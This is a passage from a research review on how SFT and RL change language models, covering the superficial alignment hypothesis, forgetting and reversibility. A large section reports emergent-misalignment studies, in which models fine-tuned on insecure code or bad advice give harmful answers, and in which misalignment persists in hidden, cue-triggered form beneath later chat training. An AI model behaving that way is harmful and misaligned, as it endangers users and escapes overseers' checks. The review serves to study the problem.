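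To test the claim about knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3 8B's pre-training data ends. Each had a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They introduced the events to the base model and to a version already fine-tuned on two-step questions about older facts. They did this either by SFT on the direct questions and answers or by putting the event in the prompt.

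| Model and source of the new facts | Direct questions correct | Two-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no new facts | 8% | 12% |
| Base model, SFT | 65% | 37% |
| Base model, prompt | 49% | 34% |
| Reasoning-trained model, no new facts | 32% | 27% |
| Reasoning-trained model, SFT | 81% | 55% |
| Reasoning-trained model, prompt | 86% | 71% |

SFT can therefore add facts. Scores on the direct questions overstate how well it does so, because the models had trained on those questions, but scores on the two-step questions also rose. Learning a hundred news items doesn't refute the hypothesis that a model's knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, but it does rule out the stronger claim that SFT cannot teach a model anything new.

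Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that training a model in reasoning helps it absorb new facts. Their figures support this better when the facts are in the prompt than when the model learns them through SFT. With the facts in the prompt, the two-step score rose by 44 points for the reasoning-trained model and 22 for the other. With SFT, it rose by 28 and 25 points respectively, so most of the reasoning-trained model's lead existed before either model learned the facts.

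### Extracting the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A transformer's earlier layers turn the prefix into a list of numbers, and its final layer turns those numbers into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as whatever a change to the final layer alone can capture. They kept the other layers of the base model fixed and trained the final one to match the aligned model's next-token probabilities. Any remaining gap between this hybrid and the aligned model would reflect deeper changes.

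| Test and Llama-2 model | Base | Base with new final layer | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths solved, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School maths solved, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests, 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

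The researchers report that the new final layer recovered, on average, 58 per cent of the aligned models' gain in maths and 78 per cent of their gain in truthfulness. In one example of what was missing, the hybrid laid out a shopping problem from the maths test step by step, as the aligned model did, and calculated the three subtotals correctly, but it added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

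Refusing harmful requests is entirely superficial on this definition, although it is the largest change in the table. The term describes where in the network a change can be made, which is a poor guide to how much the change affects users. A model also does not learn a superficial behaviour from just any alignment data. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B base model on LIMA's examples, only 13 of which respond to harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 66 to 84 per cent.

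### Task complexity

Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to imply that a few examples soon exhaust what SFT can do, while Chen and colleagues tied it to a single layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that does not depend on the training method. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$ as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that performance. If the program can also use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity becomes

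$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The model's weights don't count towards the program's length. A program that solved 90 per cent of school maths problems without a language model would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret English and plan each solution. A program that could call a language model might need little more than a prompt. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex but become simple given the pre-trained model.

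No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit on the complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds, which correspond to three common arguments for the hypothesis:

- **Few examples.** The program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers the questions.
- **Few parameters.** The program contains a small set of added weights, as in LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed.
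- **Prompts alone.** The program contains a prompt, such as URIAL's or a few solved problems.

LIMA succeeded with 1,000 training examples, and URIAL succeeded with three examples in its prompt. These results are related evidence because both methods are ways of searching for a short program, with length measured in bits. Prompts worked best when the program had to be very short, training examples at medium lengths, and added weights at the longest.

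Some of the programs were very small. On their own, the three pre-trained models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. Another program of about 500 bytes raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. The best scores on instruction following required programs of a little over a megabyte.

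The definition can accommodate Raghavendra and colleagues' results because it includes a level of performance. A task may be simple at 70 per cent accuracy and complex at 90, so accuracy can keep rising with more examples even if the first large gain takes only a few. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject limiting superficial knowledge to what a final layer can extract. They see no reason for the limit, and in their tests, training only that layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

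The definition makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The researchers do not say how short a program must be, or how well it must perform, for an adaptation to count as superficial. They also have no way to estimate a task's complexity without a model, so they cannot measure how much of the necessary information the model supplies.

They also compared models before and after post-training, which is SFT and the other training that follows pre-training. The pre-trained SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4 per cent only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. The post-trained version reached 82.8 per cent, and programs longer than about a kilobyte barely improved its score. Post-training therefore greatly reduced the program length needed to perform well, though some of this may be because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

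### From cheap elicitation to an unchanged model

It is tempting to conclude from all this that fine-tuning leaves a model much as it was. The argument has four steps:

1. A short prompt, a few examples or a few added weights can make a pre-trained model behave like an assistant.
2. So small an addition cannot contain the abilities involved, so the model must already have had them.
3. Fine-tuning that produces the same behaviour therefore adds no abilities.
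4. Fine-tuning therefore does not change what the model does.

The first step is well supported for everyday instructions. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), models began to follow instructions in general after training on responses without the instructions or on a single task such as writing poems, and even after a simple rule-based adjustment to their token probabilities. The evidence is weaker for harder tasks, since performance on maths improves steadily with more examples.

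The second step is sound up to the level of performance that the small intervention reaches. School arithmetic and a knowledge of English can't fit into 545 bytes, so the model must already have had them. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls such capabilities latent, meaning that prompting or steering can bring them out, as opposed to absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. But if a model solves 72 per cent of problems when prompted, that is no evidence that it could already solve the rest.

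The third step does not follow. Even if a simpler method can produce a behaviour, fine-tuning may have produced it differently or added something else. SFT on the news events added facts, and Chen and colleagues' new final layer left more than 40 per cent of the maths gain unexplained. To show that fine-tuning added no ability, one would have to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model under the best prompts and steering anyone can find.

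Even if the third step were true, the fourth would fail, because a model doesn't necessarily do everything it can do. In Chen and colleagues' results for Llama-2 7B, the base model gave harmful answers to 66 per cent of harmful requests, but to only 7 per cent with URIAL's prompt, so it was clearly able to refuse. The aligned model gave no harmful answers, even without a special prompt. Training therefore changed the model's output distribution without a special prompt, although the ability to refuse was already latent.

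The same is true of the poem-trained models when prompts are unlike their training data. They wrote in the style of that data when an instruction resembled it, but answered other kinds of instruction normally, which base models rarely do. Narrow SFT had therefore changed free generation well outside its own subject. Behaviour this easy to bring out may also be easy to remove, but how long the change lasts is a separate question.

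## How deeply fine-tuning changes a model and how easily the change is undone

The claim that a model's pre-trained tendencies override its fine-tuning can mean three things. For example, a model fine-tuned to say it doesn't know the answers to obscure trivia questions might later invent one. The table lists the possible explanations and the evidence that would support each.

| What "override" could mean | Evidence for it |
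|---|---|
| Fine-tuning never changed the old behaviour outside the training prompts. | The model admits ignorance of trivia, but on other subjects it invents answers as often as before. |
| Fine-tuning suppressed the old behaviour without removing it. | The model stops inventing answers on many kinds of prompt, but a small change to its weights brings the habit back, or it relearns the habit faster than a comparable model that never had it. |
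| The old behaviour returns under further training. | The model starts inventing answers again after training on something unrelated, such as maths problems. |

Suppression still changes free generation, because users see different behavior. Fast relearning is evidence of suppression only alongside a comparison model, since a capable model can pick up almost any habit from a few examples. Likewise, we learn little from a habit returning under further training if the new data demonstrates that habit, since a model trained on invented answers, for example, will invent answers whatever its history.

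### A thin wrapper over intact abilities

The idea that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place comes largely from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They used small models and artificial tasks, so they knew which abilities each model had. In their main experiment, they pre-trained a transformer to count the occurrences of a given letter in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more b than a, so a model that could already count a's could get the answer by counting them and adding one.

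Models took this shortcut when only 1 in 1,000 counting examples in pre-training had involved b. They failed on strings that broke the pattern and seemed to lose the ability to count a's. But when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the models could count a's again and got worse at the new task. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could also still find the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small, localized change on top of an old ability a wrapper.

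The wrapper was thinner when the fine-tuning learning rate was lower. Probes recovered the old count most easily when that rate was a hundredth of the pre-training rate. At a tenth, they recovered it less well in the models that had learned the shortcut. These models relearned to count a's somewhat faster than a model that had only ever learned to count b's, taking about 3,000 updates rather than 4,500. Models that had been trained to count b's more often in pre-training relearned in 100 to 1,000 updates.

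In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models that write simple English stories to stop writing plot twists, using several methods, then trained them to write twists again. The control model's pre-training data contained no twists.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 updates | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned models that had mostly stopped | 12%, 12% | 56%, 44% | 69%, 81% | 75%, 81% |
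| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models relearned faster, which supports the idea that fine-tuning had suppressed their ability to write twists rather than erased it. Four other fine-tuned models were still writing twists in 31 to 69 per cent of their stories before the retraining began, so they had less to relearn, and their speed is weaker evidence of suppression. Nearly all the percentages match whole-number counts out of 16, which suggests that the samples were very small.

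### The weights that SFT and RL change

If fine-tuning only added a wrapper, it would make a small change in a few places. In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) looked for the changes that training on school maths problems made to OLMo-2, a full-size model with 7 billion weights. They trained one copy with SFT on solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and another with RL on its own solutions to the same problems.

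SFT and RL both made their largest changes to the query and key matrices, which determine how much attention a token pays to each earlier token. SFT changed the weights much more overall. It also made larger changes to the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, which earlier research had linked to recalling facts. On held-out maths solutions, the KL divergence from the original model rose early in SFT and levelled off at a high value, while in RL it rose slowly and stayed much lower. SFT brought larger gains on the maths test MATH-500 and larger losses on several tests of knowledge.

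The experiment can't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that SFT replaces existing capabilities. SFT used a learning rate about 50 times higher than RL, because each method worked badly at the other's rate, and larger steps move the weights further. SFT also trained on another model's text, while RL trained on the model's own, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

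Rajani and colleagues then tested whether the middle-layer changes had caused the loss of knowledge by freezing those feed-forward blocks during SFT. Scores on one set of hard science questions rose above the original model's, but scores on other knowledge tests got worse. Training only the query and key matrices also failed to prevent the loss, and it left the model below its starting score on MATH-500. The size and location of a weight change are therefore poor predictors of what a model has lost.

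### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a bolder claim than Jain and colleagues. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they argue that an aligned model tends to go back to its pre-trained behaviour when further training disturbs it, which they call elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a likely token ($p = 0.5$) takes one bit and an unlikely one ($p = 0.01$) takes 6.6. Lower loss therefore means a smaller file. Now suppose one model with limited capacity has to compress a huge pre-training set $\mathcal{D}_1$, a small alignment set $\mathcal{D}_2$ and an even smaller new set $\mathcal{D}_3$. It saves the most space by favouring the largest set. As $\mathcal{D}_3$ grows, the model compresses both older sets less well, but the alignment set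 suffers far more. Ji and colleagues compare the two sets to a stiff spring and a weak one joined end to end:

$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta_2,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the KL divergence between the model and dataset $i$. If the pre-training set is 100 times as large as the alignment set, a disturbance that moves the model 0.01 away from the first moves it about 1 away from the second.

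The theorem describes a model that learns from all three datasets together, but real training uses them in order, and the latest data can have far more influence than its size would suggest, as LIMA's thousand examples did. The proof also assumes that the probability distribution over responses has a particular mathematical form, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory.

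They tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that a model is easier to move back towards its pre-trained state than away from it. They saved three checkpoints during SFT and collected each one's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later answers (forward) and later checkpoints on earlier answers (backward). Across three Llama models and three datasets, the training loss was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons. For Llama-2 7B trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the loss was 0.167 going from the third checkpoint back to the first and 0.235 going forward. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

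These losses were measured on different texts, however, so they can't show on their own whether a model tends to revert. If an early checkpoint writes more predictable answers than a later one, any model will reach a lower loss on the early checkpoint's answers, whether or not it tends to revert.

The second prediction is rebound, meaning that a more thoroughly aligned model reverts faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. Models with more positive training started out more positive, declined faster after a little negative training, and ended up more negative than the others. The decline then slowed. The initial decline was steeper in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, and in TinyLlama models pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens than in those pre-trained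 on 2 trillion.

The most positive models ended up the most negative, which is surprising and not what a simple account of learning and forgetting would predict. Training on negative reviews teaches a model to write them, so this result doesn't test whether old behaviour returns by itself. Models trained more on reviews may have learned the opposite tone faster because they had already learned the task. Larger models and those with more pre-training may also learn faster from any data.

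A better test of the theory would be its prediction that even unrelated data should erode alignment first. There is some evidence of such erosion. Thinking Machines' model lost much of its instruction following after training on company documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples removed the advantage in compassion towards animals that a model had gained from training on documents. Neither result shows that the cause is a pull towards the largest dataset, since new training can also overwrite earlier learning regardless of how much data it came from.

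Another possible reason for fragility is that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding from earlier research.

### When another model's chat answers lower maths scores

The researchers who trained models on pirate answers also investigated why off-model SFT damages maths ability. They fine-tuned several student models on other models' replies to Alpaca prompts, mostly with LoRA, and tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but did worse in competition maths, especially on the hardest questions. A multiple-choice answer takes one token, while an olympiad solution may take thousands, so the damage appeared where the students had to write out long reasoning.

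They considered four explanations.

Imitation of a weak teacher doesn't fully explain the loss, although a student might pick up a teacher's general level of ability even from ordinary chat. Qwen models also got worse after training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are much stronger than they are. Across all the teacher-student pairs, a regression predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good at the task. Weaker teachers tended to do more damage, but this pattern came mostly from the Llama models.

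The perplexity of the teacher's replies was only weakly related to the damage. This counts against the explanation that fitting text the student finds very unlikely pushes its weights a long way in unhelpful directions. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher had a higher perplexity than its chat replies but did much less harm.

The fine-tuned student's poor maths doesn't seem to come from noise that training adds to the weights, since noise should harm the student everywhere. The researchers fine-tuned the student on a mix of its own replies, labelled "mode A" in the system prompt, and the teacher's replies, labelled "mode B". The student then did badly on maths in mode B but kept its ability in mode A, although the weights were the same in both.

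The researchers favour the explanation that **the student adopts a style of reasoning that it uses badly**. Qwen models usually write maths in LaTeX, a notation for formulas, but stopped after training on replies from an 8-billion-weight Llama model. If the old style supports the old ability, restoring the style should restore the ability. This fits the student's recovery after a little training on its own earlier chat replies. Starting a solution with some of the original Qwen's text also helped a fine-tuned Qwen much more than it helped Llama models.

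Two further results fit the same explanation. Some Qwen models can answer either directly or after written reasoning. When the researchers trained these models only on direct replies and then turned reasoning back on, the fine-tuning did less damage. In another test, the researchers put examples of the teacher's answers in the training prompts, so that the student could learn to tie the style to the prompt, and removed the examples at test time. This reduced the damage in two large models, but not in Llama-70B or the smallest Qwen.

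The researchers describe these findings as weak evidence individually but convincing in combination. The recovery clearly shows that much of the maths ability had survived, because a little general chat can't teach olympiad mathematics. It is less clear that style is the cause, since training on a student's old text would tend to restore anything else that had changed. The researchers also did not test exposure bias as an explanation, although accumulating errors would produce the same contrast between one-token answers and long solutions. Style and exposure bias could work together if a model makes more mistakes per step in a style it has rarely used.

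Not all of the loss was easy to reverse. With 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, a fine-tuned Qwen model came closer to the original model but did not match it. RL restored the scores of some students but not others. Since LoRA might limit how deep the damage goes, the researchers repeated the experiment while training all the weights. The Qwen models recovered fully after training on their own text, but Llama-70B recovered only partly.

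The pirate answers did little damage, although they also changed the student's style. Presumably a model told to talk like a pirate changes its vocabulary but still breaks problems into steps as usual. If so, how much SFT harms a model depends less on how different the new answers sound than on whether the model can still reason the way it learned to.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The maths losses show that SFT can change a model's behaviour beyond the training prompts, but one could describe them as damage to an old skill. In emergent misalignment, SFT on a narrow task gives a model new behaviour on unrelated questions.

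Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model a small set of harmless questions unrelated to code. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent before fine-tuning, and the rate reached about 50 per cent in some newer models. Training on secure code did not have this effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The effect therefore depends on what the surrounding conversation implies about the assistant as well as on the flaws in the code.

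*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result with bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars listed robbing a bank first. Each dataset again had 6,000 examples, and fine-tuning on matching sets of good advice did not produce this result.

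SFT on bad advice can add a tendency toward misalignment, rather than just exposing one by removing safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Before SFT, it gave some bad answers in a few narrow areas, about 7 per cent overall, but was not broadly misaligned. After SFT on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same training.

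Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with RL instead of fixed demonstrations, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers it had written itself. Evidently, training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior beyond that task with or without teacher forcing.

### Why the change spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread of misalignment to personas, the kinds of character that a model learns to imitate in pre-training. Some characters are more likely than others to give bad advice, so training on such advice can lower the loss by strengthening them. These characters also behave badly in other situations. The researchers looked for them using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and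 weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in previously well-behaved models. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

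On this account, fine-tuning selects bad behaviour that the model learned in pre-training, just as it selects the behaviour of a helpful assistant under the superficial alignment hypothesis. If so, the model learns in pre-training to imitate villains as well as helpful experts, and describing fine-tuning as overcoming a single pre-trained tendency is misleading.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, explains emergent misalignment without referring to characters. They point out that a model stores its features in overlapping form, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours. If fine-tuning strengthens a feature that lies near harmful ones, it strengthens the harmful ones too.

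In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the spread of misalignment to a new prompt depends on how closely the prompt resembles the training data. They collected 822 real chat prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, models tended to give more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

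The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well one can predict the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues used the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, and they averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. The scores came from a language model whose ratings correlated at 0.60 with a human's. Even so, the pattern held across many layers and all 12 combinations.

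They also found that changing the format of the data while keeping the content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as Python functions, cut misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. The internal change differed as well. In an OLMo model, the directions associated with misalignment after training on medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04, so no single "evil" direction can account for both.

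Li and colleagues regard this as evidence against personas, partly because a model told to play an evil character shows no such decline with distance. It is evidence against a complete switch to one evil character, but it is compatible with a persona that fine-tuning makes likely in some contexts and unlikely in others. Later experiments on undoing the change also suggest such a persona.

### How easily the new behaviour goes away

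Early results suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 updates on four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1 per cent. Training the misaligned model instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5 per cent in the same number of updates.

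Rao and colleagues suggest that part of such a recovery can be an artefact of answer length. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and misalignment dropped sharply after just 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. The model may have been responding to the length of the answers as much as to their content. This does not overturn Wang and colleagues' earlier result, because Rao and colleagues tested only one model and used different data.

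More seriously, the usual questions can miss misalignment that remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. They asked the models the usual questions twice, once normally and once with a system prompt that requested the answer as a Python string, as in a coding task.

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, coding format | GPT-4.1, coding format |
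|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the coding format, misalignment stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. With the coding format, some misalignment appeared when as little as 5 per cent of the data was insecure code. Wang and colleagues had found that with 5 per cent bad data, the feature for dubious characters was already more active inside the model, although the model still scored zero for misalignment on ordinary questions.

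The cue for misaligned answers can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained something poisonous. The model gave harmless suggestions to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Training on insecure code for teaching purposes, the control that had seemed harmless, also made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

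Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on helpful chat, as a developer might do to repair them. Even after 10,000 chat examples, models that passed the standard questions could still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task. Only 6,000 examples had produced the misalignment, yet the chat training suppressed it without removing it. If dataset size alone decided which behaviour survived, as the spring comparison suggests, the larger and more recent chat dataset should have prevented misaligned answers on coding prompts too. Behaviour learned in SFT can evidently persist beneath later training, as behaviour learned in pre-training can.

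## Whether training on the model's own outputs makes the difference

Rajani and colleagues' comparison of SFT with RL changed both the training method and the source of the training text, as many other comparisons do. Researchers can separate these two changes because the simplest form of RL has the same loss as SFT.

### RL as SFT on correct samples

Suppose a model answers a prompt $x$, and the reward $R(x,y)$ is 1 if the response $y$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. RL changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward fastest, which is the gradient

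$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Wrong responses have a reward of zero, so they contribute nothing to the update. The update is therefore the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the correct responses, multiplied by the share of responses that are correct. Apart from that multiplier, this is the SFT update on the model's own correct responses. SFT can also have a similar weighting. If a developer samples eight responses to every prompt and keeps all the correct ones, a prompt that the model usually solves contributes more demonstrations than one it rarely solves.

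Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove this equivalence and also show that, of all the distributions that are always correct, the model's own correct samples form the one closest to the model in KL divergence. Suppose a model gives a short correct answer with probability 0.3, a long correct answer with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. Discarding the wrong answers leaves a target of 0.75 for the short answer and 0.25 for the long one, which keeps the model's three-to-one ratio. The KL divergence from this target to the model is $\log(0.75/0.3)$, or 0.92. For a tutor who always writes the long answer, it is $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30.

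The equivalence holds for one update at a time, because RL draws new samples after each update, while ordinary SFT keeps using the old ones. Most RL methods also learn from wrong answers. GRPO, used in most of the experiments below, samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If four answers out of ten are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of +0.6 and each wrong one −0.4, before rescaling. Subtracting the average makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction for a given prompt. So if RL and SFT produce different models, the most likely reason is the source of the text they train on.

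### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Fine-tuning affects how well a model's learning carries over to altered versions of the task and whether the model keeps the abilities it already had, and a single score can hide these two outcomes. Most of the evidence in favour of on-policy data is about keeping old abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they trained many models with different settings to compare SFT and RL at the same level of success. Their RL included no penalty for moving away from the original model. They measured the language models' forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and instruction following. RL models kept nearly the same scores on these benchmarks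 as they improved at the new task, whereas SFT models lost more the better they learned it. Larger Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, showed the same trade-off under SFT on the chemistry questions.

To look for the cause, the researchers built a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A small network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the picture shows an even one, or any odd digit if it shows an odd one. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The network first learned this task from randomly chosen correct answers, and also learned to recognise items of clothing. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured the decline in its clothing recognition. RL rewarded every correct digit equally. One of the SFT datasets labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, so the network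 could fit it only by giving up most of the correct answers it already produced.

Forgetting depended on how far the network's answers on the digit task had moved from the original network's, as measured by KL divergence. The same curve related forgetting to this divergence for both SFT and RL, and it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71 per cent.

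The SFT loss does not cause forgetting by itself. If forgetting depends on how far the model diverges from the original, SFT should cause little forgetting when its demonstrations stay close to the original model. For each picture, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the always-correct distribution closest to the original model's and drew SFT labels from it. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

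They also tested whether learning from wrong answers protects old abilities, using four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Source of the answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's current samples | Simple RL with rewards of 0 and 1 | GRPO |
| Stored answers from other models | SFT | SimPO, which favours a correct answer over a wrong one |

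The methods that used samples from the current model forgot less and stayed closer to the original model. Whether a method used wrong answers made little difference.

This is good evidence that the source of the text matters, but the stored answers are older than the current samples and were written by other models. GPT-4o wrote the correct chemistry answers, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 wrote the maths solutions for the main experiment. The LessWrong study of off-model SFT found that another model's style can do damage by itself. A fairer test would include stored answers that the model itself had written.

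### Fresh samples and stored samples

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic game Countdown. They then measured how accuracy changed on the other tasks, on competition maths and on two safety tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points, listing the gain on the trained task first and the average change elsewhere second. A larger Llama model wrote the SFT demonstrations. REINFORCE is a simple RL method that doesn't subtract a group average.

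| Trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +25.2, −27.8 | +17.8, −7.7 | +18.4, −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1, −38.5 | +8.6, +0.1 | +14.6, +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5, −36.4 | +7.5, +0.8 | +60.4, +0.5 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO on every task but forgot far less than SFT, so GRPO's group average mainly helps a model learn. Adding a penalty to GRPO for moving away from the original model made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following.

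Some of these losses may be changes in how a model answers, which can hide an ability without destroying it. After SFT on Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of ordinary chat fell from 41.6 per cent to zero. A model that had stopped writing ordinary answers would get this score even if it had kept all its knowledge. In the off-model study, a little training on old chat answers restored much of what the student models had seemed to lose.

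For a fairer test, Chen and colleagues sampled answers from each model before training, kept the correct ones, and used them for SFT. The models still forgot a great deal, so a model can clearly forget while learning from text it generated itself. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on general knowledge, its accuracy on other tasks fell by 14.0 points with its own stored answers, 11.9 with the larger Llama model's answers, and 0.5 with GRPO. The source of the text sometimes matters a lot, though. When a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on instruction following, it lost 6.9 points with its own answers and 26.2 with the larger model's.

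The researchers then changed only how recently the samples were generated. Two Qwen models generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts and trained on the correct ones. They repeated this until they did as well on the new task as models trained on the larger model's answers, and they forgot little or nothing. This is still SFT with the usual loss, but the samples are up to one pass out of date.

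Training a model on its own stored correct answers does a surprising amount of harm, given that these are in theory the closest possible target. A probable reason is that the model makes two passes over just a few answers to each prompt (at most five in this experiment), rather than learning from the whole distribution they came from. It can then lower the loss by making those exact answers far more likely than they were. Thinking Machines gave a similar explanation for a model that got worse when trained on its own stored samples. Regularly generating new answers keeps the model from concentrating on one small set for long.

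The age of the samples also doesn't fully explain the difference. Chen and colleagues saved the answers a model produced during RL and used them for ordinary SFT. The resulting model forgot only slightly more than the one trained with RL, although the answers were no longer fresh. This agrees with what Shenfeld and colleagues found when they used SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs. Chen and colleagues say it is still unknown why RL's answers make such good demonstrations.

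### Two explanations of the forgetting results

Chen and colleagues explain their results by the direction of KL divergence that each method minimizes. SFT minimizes forward KL, while RL with a penalty for moving away from the original model minimizes reverse KL. Reverse KL lets a model cover only part of the target distribution, so one might expect RL to forget more.

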